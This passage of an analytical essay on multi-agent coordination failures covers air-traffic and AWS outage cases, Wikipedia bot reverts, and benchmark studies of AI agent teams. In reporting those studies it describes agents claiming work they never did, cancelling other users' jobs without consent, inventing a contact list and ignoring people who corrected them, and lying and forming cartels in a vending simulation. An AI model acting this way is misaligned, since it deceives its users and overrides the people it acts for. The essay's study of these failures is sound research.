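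Again, more careful individuals could have prevented the accident. The BFU calculates that the controller needed to order the descent by 21:33:49, a minute before he did, and thinks he could normally have handled the three aircraft in his charge. But he was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance had switched off his visual collision alarm without his knowledge, and his telephone lines were not working.

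The Tupolev's commander could have obeyed TCAS. A copilot who had no duties on that flight twice pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but nobody took up his objection. As in the hidden profile experiments, the group had the decisive fact but did not use it. The BFU thinks the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. He had told them about the other aircraft and sounded urgent, and they may not have known that TCAS was giving the other crew the opposite instruction.

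The Boeing's crew, by contrast, followed their procedures correctly in the BFU's view, but their descent was still one of the two actions that were fatal in combination.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they could not reach him. Such a rule normally stops two controllers from giving conflicting orders. Here, because the call to Zurich could not get through, following the rule meant not warning the pilots.

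Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot reference site Code7700, confirms that ICAO now gives TCAS this priority. Following TCAS is preferable because it recalculates the danger every second and gives both crews matching instructions, whereas the controller at Zurich was instructing only one crew.

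A written rule doesn't guarantee that every crew will follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. According to a news item that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, Swiss investigators found that one crew had followed TCAS only at first and then obeyed the controller. The BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions automatically to controllers' screens. That would address the cause more directly, because a controller who can see the instruction has no reason to contradict it.

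### How two programs emptied an address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. In October 2025, two copies of a program accidentally disabled a database that much of AWS depends on, disrupting its Northern Virginia region for more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the disruption started.

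Computers find one another through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. The addresses for the DynamoDB database change constantly as Amazon adds machines or removes faulty ones. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run in separate locations and independently of one another, so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

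Before starting a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of records, which is normally quick. On 19 October, one Enactor had unusually long delays. The table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened next.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Faster Enactor | Plan behind the main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | 99 |
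| 2 | Waits and retries | Applies plan 120 to every record | 120 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100 to the main record | Starts deleting plans much older than 120 | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 | None |

The check at step 1 was correct when the delayed Enactor made it but out of date by step 3. The clean-up at step 4 would have been harmless if plan 100 had no longer been in use. Once the faster Enactor deleted that plan, the main record contained no addresses, and programs trying to reach the database could not find it. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

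Neither action alone would have emptied the record. Without the clean-up, the record would presumably have pointed to outdated addresses until an Enactor applied the next plan. Without the late update, the clean-up would have removed an unused file.

Each Enactor did what it was programmed to do, so only the programmers could have been more careful. Repeating the check immediately before each update would have made the accident much less likely, but another Enactor could still have acted between the check and the update. To rule this out, the check and the update must be a single indivisible step that rejects any plan older than the one already in the record. AWS did use indivisible updates to prevent simultaneous changes from leaving a record with a mixture of two plans, but these updates did not stop a complete but outdated plan from replacing a newer one.

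A single Enactor would have avoided the race, but its failure would have stopped all updates. Using several independent Enactors protected the system if one broke, but left it vulnerable if one was slow. The company's summary may not describe the whole interaction. It mentions two Enactors, but *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DEV Community's write-up of a talk by an AWS engineer, describes a race among three.

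Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but other automatic systems then interfered with one another. The physical servers that run customers' virtual machines need a regularly renewed lease from a management program, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the management programs tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, and the failures added more attempts to the queue. The programs made no further progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of them.

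Later that morning, automatic health checks began testing new servers whose network connections were not yet ready. The checks failed, so the system took working equipment out of service, then returned it when the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the checking system, which put more equipment out of service. Like the players who mistook an accident for a defection, the system treated a communication fault as a sign that the machine at the other end had failed.

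AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before using them again. It also planned to limit how much capacity could be removed when health checks failed, and to slow incoming work when queues grew long. The limit on removing capacity resembles the one that helped in Brooks and Lesser's study, where traffic lights had also been reacting too strongly to one another.

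### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Nobody disputes that harm occurred in the first three cases. With Wikipedia's bots, it can be hard to tell whether the programs are even in conflict. Bots are automated editors that do repetitive work such as correcting links and removing vandalism. Volunteers write and run them, often without knowing much about one another's bots.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied how often bots reverted each other's edits, restoring a page to an earlier version, in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. Over those ten years on the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people about three times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues called these exchanges sterile fights and thought they came from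 a lack of coordination.

Many of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. At the time, each language edition kept its own list of these links. If two bots matched the articles differently, each could keep reversing the other's edits, even though neither was faulty by its own standards. This would be a familiar kind of miscoordination, in which both lists are workable but the bots share no rule for choosing between them.

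In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis and came to a very different conclusion. They read the page histories and the comments that bots left with their edits, then used patterns in the comments to classify reverts on a large scale. The great majority were routine maintenance, and some were closer to collaboration than to conflict.

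Redirects show how this can happen. Suppose the page "Film" automatically sends readers to an article called "Cinema". Editors rename the article "Motion picture", and bot A updates the redirect to match. A year later, the editors change the name back, and bot B updates the redirect again. The redirect page is now identical to its earlier version, so a program that looks for reverts counts B's edit as a revert of A's. But both bots were following the same rule, and either would have made the other's edit.

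The average of 105 reverts is also hard to interpret without a count of edits. A bot may make many thousands of edits, far more than most people do, so it can have many more reverts even if a much smaller proportion of its edits are disputed. Long gaps between reverts are ambiguous too. Two bots may be repeatedly undoing each other's edits as each returns to the page on its regular round, or the facts about the page may have changed twice.

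The critics' interpretation is stronger for most of the reverts because they examined what the edits were for, but some bots may still have come into conflict. An investigator can tell the cases apart by asking whether bot A's rules would still have produced its version when bot B replaced it. In the redirect example, they would not have. If two bots keep replacing each other's links while nothing else about the articles changes, they are in conflict.

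This makes it harder to define conflict by its effects, because whether an edit undoes another's work or updates it depends on what the work was meant to achieve. A log of changes doesn't always contain that information. On Wikipedia, the comments provided some of it, and bots that gave no reasons for their edits would have been much harder to classify.

The main change came in 2013, before either study appeared, when Wikipedia moved most of the links between languages to Wikidata, a shared database with one record for each subject. An editor or bot could then correct a link in one place for all languages, so the bots had far fewer separate lists to reconcile.

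### What these cases cannot tell us

Investigators know how an accident ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. According to Leveson and colleagues, an Air Combat Command official told GAO that the shootdown in Iraq involved more than 130 mistakes. But nobody counted the mistakes on missions that ended safely, and if an ordinary day had 120, the number would explain very little about the shootdown.

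When a disaster requires several things to go wrong together, correcting any one of them would have prevented it, so in hindsight a more careful individual would nearly always have prevented the accident. The fighter pilots, the AWACS crew, the Zurich controller and the Tupolev's commander could each have prevented an accident by being more careful. But this does not show that any of them was unusually careless, or that more careful people would have been a better remedy than a clearer rule.

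The evidence is also uneven. The fighter pilots testified while under investigation for negligent homicide, and the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on the video recorder that would have shown what he saw. Investigators have never fully explained why his equipment did not show a friendly identification. The Air Force board's president blamed the code that the helicopters were using, but GAO called this conclusion wrong. At Überlingen the recorders survived and the BFU's job was not to assign blame, so its account is probably the most reliable of the four. The main account of the AWS outage comes from AWS itself.

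All these accidents except the Wikipedia dispute also became known because they were disasters. Air forces and aviation authorities open large inquiries when people die. In its *Post-Event Summaries*, AWS promises a public report only when a problem broadly and significantly affects customers. If an outdated plan had replaced a newer one for a few seconds and then disappeared, outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

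We therefore can't tell from a collection of disasters which arrangements are dangerous. Suppose nine out of ten mid-air collisions happened while a single controller was on duty. If centres had one controller on duty 90% of the time, the arrangement made no difference. If they had one on duty only 10% of the time, collisions were 81 times as frequent with one controller. The accident reports would look the same either way.

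People who work within an arrangement have the opposite problem, since they mostly see it work. If working with one controller at night caused a collision on one night in a thousand, a centre would still have a 37% chance of getting through a thousand nights without a collision. Its managers could honestly say the practice had been safe for almost three years. The BFU found that the Swiss company had never done a risk assessment of its night shift.

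## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Unlike accident reports, experiments let researchers compare a team of AI agents with a single agent by giving both the same work hundreds of times and counting how often each succeeds. But the single agent knows everything the team members know between them, can see all the work in progress, and has no colleagues who can undo its work. Researchers can't tell from a gap in success rates alone which of these differences caused it.

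### Two coding agents and one program

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, created 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task calls for two new features that affect the same part of a program. In one task, both features change how a program stores images. The first concerns whether the images can be altered, and the second adds backups. The researchers made sure the features were compatible by writing a joint solution that passed all the tests. But in 77% of tasks, their separate solutions for the two features conflicted.

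Two agents each implement one feature. Each sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the program, but can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. If the changes overlap in a way that software can't reconcile, the pair fails. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent using the same model. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks, single agents seldom succeeded either, so the gap was smaller.

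In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, but this decline was steeper than it would be if features succeeded or failed independently. In that case, a rate of 68.6% for two features would mean 82.8% for each one, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%.

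The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but pairs that could talk did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. Khatua and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. Suppose one agent agrees to edit lines 10 to 40 and the other lines 50 to 80. Their changes will merge cleanly, but if one agent's code measures time in seconds and the other's expects milliseconds, the program still won't work.

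Early and specific messages seem to help most with the first part of this problem. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. The difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels, so it probably doesn't arise only because agents plan more on easy tasks.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failures and assigned each to one of three causes.

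| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent announced where it would insert some code, but its partner carried on as if that code would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at certain lines and reported it done, but the merged program did not contain it |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

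In failures of expectation, the partner already had the information but didn't use it, much as groups in the hidden profile experiments ignored facts that somebody had mentioned. Khatua and colleagues suspect that this happens partly because training teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify, including a partner's reports of its own work, but they did not test this. Failures of commitment were hard to catch because each agent worked on a separate copy and could not check the other's claims.

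The percentages are rough, since 42% of 50 is only 21 cases. They also come only from failures, like the 130 mistakes before the shootdown in Iraq, so we don't know how often agents in successful pairs broke a promise or ignored a question. Khatua and colleagues did find that successful pairs sometimes divided the work explicitly, reserved particular lines for each agent, or chose between fully described plans, which failed pairs rarely did.

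CooperBench (2026) reports later results on the same benchmark, dated 23 May, that show a much smaller gap. Pairs that shared their code through Git, the standard system for combining programmers' changes, succeeded on 51% of tasks, against 56% for a single agent. With about 650 tasks per arrangement, that difference could be due to chance. Teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad reached 61%, but took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the pairs in the original experiment could not see each other's code.

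*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an older classification that covers more than coding. It sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The second group includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which resemble the causes in the table. But several of the other kinds, such as repeating a step or disobeying the task description, can occur with only one agent, so a failure in a system with several agents is not always a multi-agent failure in the sense used here.

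### Splitting a job and hiding information

In CooperBench, each agent in a pair sees neither its partner's instructions nor its partner's code, so the experiment cannot show how much each of these matters. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tried to separate the problems caused by dividing work from those caused by missing information. He used Python classes, which combine data with several functions that use it. A short section called the constructor sets up the data. If one function stores records in a list and another looks for them in a dictionary, where every entry has a label, each function may be sound on its own but the class will fail.

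In 50 tasks, either one agent wrote all the functions or two agents each wrote half without communicating. The agents either could or could not see the constructor. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished classes passed. The differences are in percentage points and come from unrounded figures.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
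| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% | 11.2 |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% | 15.3 |
| **Cost of splitting the work** | 15.7 | 19.8 | |

Splitting the work therefore lowered the pass rate more than hiding the constructor did. The two effects were roughly additive, so neither accounted for the other. These averages cover four levels of documentation, from full descriptions with examples to only the functions' names and inputs. Even with full documentation and a visible constructor, two agents passed fewer tests than one agent did (70.8% versus 88.4%).

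Neither loss matches the one that team theory attributes to dispersed information. The constructor was hidden from both agents, so they could not have recovered it by pooling what they knew. Neither agent knew what code the other was writing at that moment, and they had not agreed beforehand how to store the data. The loss from splitting the work therefore seems to come more from the lack of an agreement than from dispersed information.

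The gap between the two agents and the single agent probably overstates the effect of splitting the work, because the experiment gave the two agents conflicting instructions. It told one always to store data as lists and the other always to use dictionaries, but gave the single agent no such instruction. Chacón Sartori argues that the gap isn't an artefact of these instructions, since it persisted when both agents could see the constructor and were told to keep it. But the conflicting instructions were still in force then. Only a comparison with two agents that had no such instructions could isolate the effect of splitting the work.

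In a further test on 53 tasks, two agents each wrote half of a class from the barest documentation, and a third agent combined the halves. When the third agent had only the same documentation, the classes passed 52.7% of tests, and giving it a list of the conflicts between the halves made no difference. When it had full documentation, they passed 88.9%, about the same as when one agent wrote the whole class from the start. Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to repair the damage. But the third agent could have used the full documentation to rewrite the class, so the result may only be further evidence that a single well-informed agent does well.

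He used Claude Sonnet 4 for these tests and found a similar gap when he repeated the main comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were old models by late 2026, so the size of the gap may not apply to newer ones.

### One agent for each user

In the coding experiments, all the agents worked on one program. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studies agents that each act for a different person but share a resource, such as a budget or a calendar. The users' requests compete, but a reasonable compromise exists. The researchers compared three arrangements: a single coordinator agent that receives and handles everyone's requests, a team whose agents can message one another, and a silent team whose agents can't. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each scenario at least 20 times per arrangement.

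The table shows how talking teams and coordinators did with the two Claude models, which took part in all four settings.

| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | Value of fixes released, as a share of the best plan | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
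| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |
| Group order | Orders that honour one user's particular request | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

In the first three settings, the score is for the whole group, so an agent may lower it by doing what its own user asked. That user would not consider this a mistake.

### A budget that nobody protects

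In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers want jobs done overnight on a shared allowance of tokens, the units of text that language models process. In one scenario, Nadia needs 72 million tokens for tests that will decide whether a product launches. Viktor needs 54 million for a research paper, Omar needs 72 million for routine checks, and Rosa needs 90 million for a project that can wait until Friday. The allowance of 100 million would cover any one of these requests, but together they total 288 million.

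All the jobs start automatically. At their planned speeds they use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the allowance runs out after a little over five hours if nobody intervenes. By then 90 of the 92 jobs are only about a third complete, and an unfinished job earns nothing. As in Manheim's threshold example, no agent's share does harm by itself, but the total ruins the result for everyone. Somebody must cancel jobs early to prevent this. If Omar and Rosa gave way and Viktor ran half his jobs, the remaining jobs would need 99 million tokens.

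Every agent could see all the jobs and the total spending on a dashboard, so they could all see the shortage. But each user told only their own agent how much their jobs mattered. Teams whose agents had no way to share this information achieved 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Letting agents talk raised these scores to 30% and 12%, still less than half of what the coordinator achieved.

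The coordinator also fell well short of the optimum, even though it had everyone's request. Like the teams, it had to infer the jobs' exact values from the users' descriptions. With Sonnet 5, the coordinator lost 68 points compared with the optimum, and the talking team lost only 20 more. Much of the shortfall in this setting therefore doesn't depend on having several agents.

Larger teams contained many agents that never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that took any action on the jobs fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. With Sonnet 5, even the average number of active agents fell, from about 2.6 to 1.6. Teams with lower participation also tended to score lower, whereas some restraint would be sensible in a task like the restart game, where one agent's action is enough. The comparison between team sizes isn't exact, because the scenarios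 also differed.

Other models had the opposite problem. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. This is conflict by the definition used here, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that cancels Omar's routine checks without asking may leave enough tokens for Nadia's tests, but Omar would still have reason to complain. Another language model judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.

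The remedy tested was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the optimum. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a lead even beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users.

That last result doesn't show that a led team is better than a coordinator, because the two had different instructions. Every lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done just as well. The researchers also had to discard many runs because calls to the models failed. They lost 101 of 500 runs with ordinary Opus 5 teams, and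 227 of 500 with Sonnet 5 teams under the most successful kind of lead.

### Too many fixes for one machine

A similar shortage arose when four agents each had to get a software fix into a release before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the fixes needed 130 minutes on a testing machine that was available for only 105. The best plan was to drop the fix for some formatting options and release the other three, which dealt with a security hole, a fault that was delaying two customers' launches, and corrupted files.

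Across the three scenarios, teams released the more important fix first in only 19% to 49% of pairs of fixes, compared with about half for a random order and 97% to 100% for the coordinator's order. The next table shows the value achieved with several remedies in the hardest scenario, as a share of the best plan's value.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
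| Talking team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the official order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and the last fix in the order must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a lead, in which everyone knows the order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the lead drops the last fix at once | 95% | 96% |

A lead without guidance made results worse in this experiment. Leads had always helped with the shared budget, but there even the simplest lead had instructions about priorities. Knowing the official order was enough for Opus 5, while Sonnet 5 did best when it was also clear who had to give way. The last four rows are based on only four or five runs each, so a difference such as 97% against 83% may mean little. The coordinator had not seen the official order either, so the best teams had information that it lacked.

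### Facts that arrive at different desks

The clinic setting comes closest to a classic problem of dispersed information. Between 17 and 52 agents each handle one caller at a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient the same day, an agent has to move another patient's routine appointment to a different slot. The agents share a calendar and patient notes.

In one scenario, Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls to postpone next week's blood test. Later his daughter calls another desk about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put her father on an antibiotic. Warfarin patients who start such a drug need a test the same day, but neither call alone shows the full danger. In another version, he gives all of this information in one call. The table compares the two versions across all the scenarios.

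| Model | Facts in one call: team | Facts in one call: coordinator | Scattered facts: team | Scattered facts: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

Scattering the facts clearly harmed the GPT-5.6-sol team, lowering its score by 36 points and the coordinator's by only 4. Sonnet 5's coordinator also did much worse with scattered facts, so part of that model's difficulty was in connecting facts it already had.

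Scattering the relevant facts among agents made almost no difference to Opus 5 teams. In 80% of the cases where they failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the session. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative such as the waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

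Paliskara and colleagues then gave the agents more instructions. The best set required agents to look for a routine appointment to move before offering an alternative, to act on what they heard about any patient even if the news came from another caller, and to book an urgent patient before doing anything else. Across all the scenarios, this set raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Sonnet 5 teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator.

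The agents could therefore avoid most of the failures without any change in who received which call. But the coordinator never got these instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team can beat a coordinator with equally good instructions. The original comparison may also have favoured the coordinator somewhat, because the researchers chose scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% during development.

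Silent teams did as well as or better than talking teams with four of the five models. On the runs that both kinds of team completed with Opus 5, silent teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients and talking teams with 69.5%. With Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Only GPT-5.6-terra did better when its agents could talk, by about three percentage points.

Agents in the silent teams could not send direct messages, but they could still read the shared notes and see every booking. In the talking teams, sending a message ended an agent's turn, so an agent that wrote to a colleague before booking might find the slot gone when it resumed. This may explain part of the difference between silent and talking teams. The success of the instruction to book first fits that explanation, but the researchers did not test it. When agents shared a budget and had no shared notes, silent teams did far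 worse than talking ones.

### Messages that arrive too late

In the last setting, 4, 8 or 16 assistants arrange a group meal or trip. In one example, Darius has coeliac disease, but according to his notes, two gluten-free side dishes are enough and the team shouldn't spend the budget on a specially certified meal for him. With those dishes, everyone's food costs $91.90 in total, and the limit is $92.00. His own assistant can read the notes, but one that can't may easily think his order is incomplete.

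In 94% to 99% of the runs where a team placed an order, depending on the model, somebody had sent the request to the agent responsible. But the system delivered messages only at the start of an agent's next turn, so the request reached the agent before it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of these runs. The final order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request arrived before the order was placed, and 19% to 36% of the time when it didn't. In the electronic mail game, the sender worries that a message may get lost, whereas here the messages got through, but often after the recipient had already acted.

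The researchers reran runs that had failed, with different remedies. The table shows how often the new run honoured the request.

| Remedy | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can place the order with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Same, with notes on each order and approval by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

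Nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second attempt without any change (first row), which shows how much luck was involved. A lead did not help, presumably because a lead can also place an order before reading its messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped a great deal. Like the lock in the restart game, the block controls when an agent may act and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

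Written rules worked less well. When the agents' instructions forbade changing another person's items without permission or ordering before everyone had chosen, the agents honoured the request in 58% of new runs with Opus 5, up from 44%, and in 61% with Sonnet 5, up from 37%. But they still made changes that went against the request in 73% of runs with Opus 5 and 58% with Sonnet 5. More than 90% of their changes to another person's items came before any message from that person's agent.

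In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent also made a claim about somebody's wishes or circumstances without having seen anything to support it. Other agents may then act on this error. Again, a language model identified these claims and people didn't check its work, and the researchers don't establish that the claims caused the failures.

### Swarms that build and swarms that search

Anthropic has tested much larger teams, though it has not always compared them with a single agent. In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game and then had to merge them into the main version.

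Anthropic measured how many proposals the agents merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but often made conflicting proposals and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both groups completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

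Keeping to separate files can be a good way to coordinate. Khatua and colleagues found that successful pairs often reserved parts of the code. It becomes a weakness if the parts don't fit together, which the merge rate doesn't measure. The games were bad with every model. They did not run at a speed people could play, and their controls were baffling. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. No single agent built a game for comparison, so the experiment shows how different models coordinate but not whether a team did better than one agent would have.

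Some kinds of work suit teams better than others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several forms of team on different tasks. Paliskara and colleagues put the number of configurations in the study at 260. Teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can investigate parts of a question separately. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every form of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, not percentage points.

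Anthropic's search for security flaws is a task of the first kind, because one agent's failure to notice a flaw doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same 15 open-source projects, a shared forum and instructions to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

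The team thus used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000. But the independent agents were confined to the core code, while the team could search anywhere and made roughly half its findings outside the core. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The team built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped, but much of its advantage could have come from being free to search easier places. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

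## Does the fault lie in the game or in the agents?

Some experiments with AI teams suggest that developers should build better agents, and others suggest a need for better rules. Anthropic's backend experiment gave every model the same conflicting tasks, and only some models usually made peace. Paliskara and colleagues kept the same models but stopped them from placing a group order while they had unread messages, and many more orders were correct.

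The case for better rules has three premises:

1. In some situations every agent does the best it can with its information, and the group still does worse than it could under other rules.
2. Real agents are often in such situations.
3. Improving each agent leaves the situation as it was.

Therefore such failures call for changed rules, roles or information, not better agents.

The restart game establishes the first premise. Neither copy of the maintenance program can do better by itself, but both do much better once a designer labels one of them "primary".

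The answer depends on whether the agents' goals count as part of the game. Game theorists count them as part of it. In the version of the lake that is a prisoner's dilemma, the dilemma would disappear if each crew came to care about the total catch. If the other crew held back, holding back would then be worth 6 and overfishing 4. If the other crew overfished, they would be worth 4 and 2. A game theorist would call this a different game. A developer who had trained two fishing programs to value the total catch would say that the lake was the same and the agents were better. The developer's usage is more practical for questions about AI. It treats goals as part of the agents, and the game as what agents can do, what they can see and what follows from their actions.

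### How often agents are already doing their best

An agent was not doing its best if it could have improved the result by changing only its own behaviour, using only what it knew. Many of the failures in the experiments were errors by this standard. The coding agent that reported a check it had never written could have written the check. The clinic agents that knew all the facts about an urgent patient could have booked that patient for the same day.

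Anthropic puts part of the blame on its models too. It thinks every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but that the models aren't disposed to act on this unless prompted.

It is also unclear how often agents work together outside the laboratory. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected several agents on purpose. Some customer-service systems used more than one, but often only one was active at a time, and it received the whole context from the previous agent. Agents could still interact by accident, through documents, calendars or code that their users shared. These interactions fit the structural argument best, because nobody has given the agents roles or told them about one another.

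Some failures come from both an agent's ordinary error and a poor setup. Reid and colleagues describe one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list.

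The invented list and the empty file were errors that a single agent could have avoided. But an agent that found the file had some reason to trust it, at least at first, because files in a shared folder usually have a real source. A record of who had created the file, and from what, could have exposed the mistake without making any agent more capable. Reid and colleagues argue that multi-agent failures "do not decompose across individual agents". That is true of the double restart, but the search for the contact list decomposes fairly well into two faults. Anyone could add files to the folder without giving a source, and the group was slow to believe the people correcting it.

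### What better agents can change

Anthropic concludes from its experiments that making individual agents more intelligent or better aligned doesn't naturally lead to coordination. The evidence supports this if it means that coordination isn't automatic. The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and some newer models avoided conflicting changes to the fantasy game mainly by keeping to their own files.

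Anthropic's results show that better agents can help. More capable models did better at using facts that only one member of a group held, and copies of Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in a setting where older models kept fighting. Changing how the agents were organized did not reliably help, since assigning roles or a chief executive made little difference to the games.

Anderson reports a case in which training changed agents' behaviour under the same rules. In Vending Bench Arena, where AI agents run competing vending machine businesses, some Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. These agents were competitors, so we can learn little about partial information from this case.

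Manheim gives a more theoretical reason to doubt that better agents are enough. Every agent works with a simplified model of its surroundings, which include other agents that are modelling it in turn. His example is Texas hold'em poker. Even ignoring betting, two players face about 2.8 trillion possible combinations of cards, and three players face roughly a thousand times as many. With betting, players must also guess what each bet reveals and what it is meant to hide. If all the agents become more sophisticated, each has more to model, so their models may never catch up. But an agent can do well with an imperfect model. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 without solving the game.

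Capable agents can also change the situation they are in. Some agents agreed to replace a fight with a truce or a performance contest, and successful pairs of coding agents divided up the files. This is the most serious problem for the structural argument, because a better agent may be one that proposes better rules.

The ability has limits. The two copies at the hung server can't communicate, so neither can propose anything to the other. Agents that can communicate must still agree on whose proposal to adopt, and three agents may each suggest the contest they expect to win. So the claim that improving agents doesn't change the situation holds best when agents can't communicate, don't know about each other or have no time to negotiate.

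### Two agents that would each wait for permission

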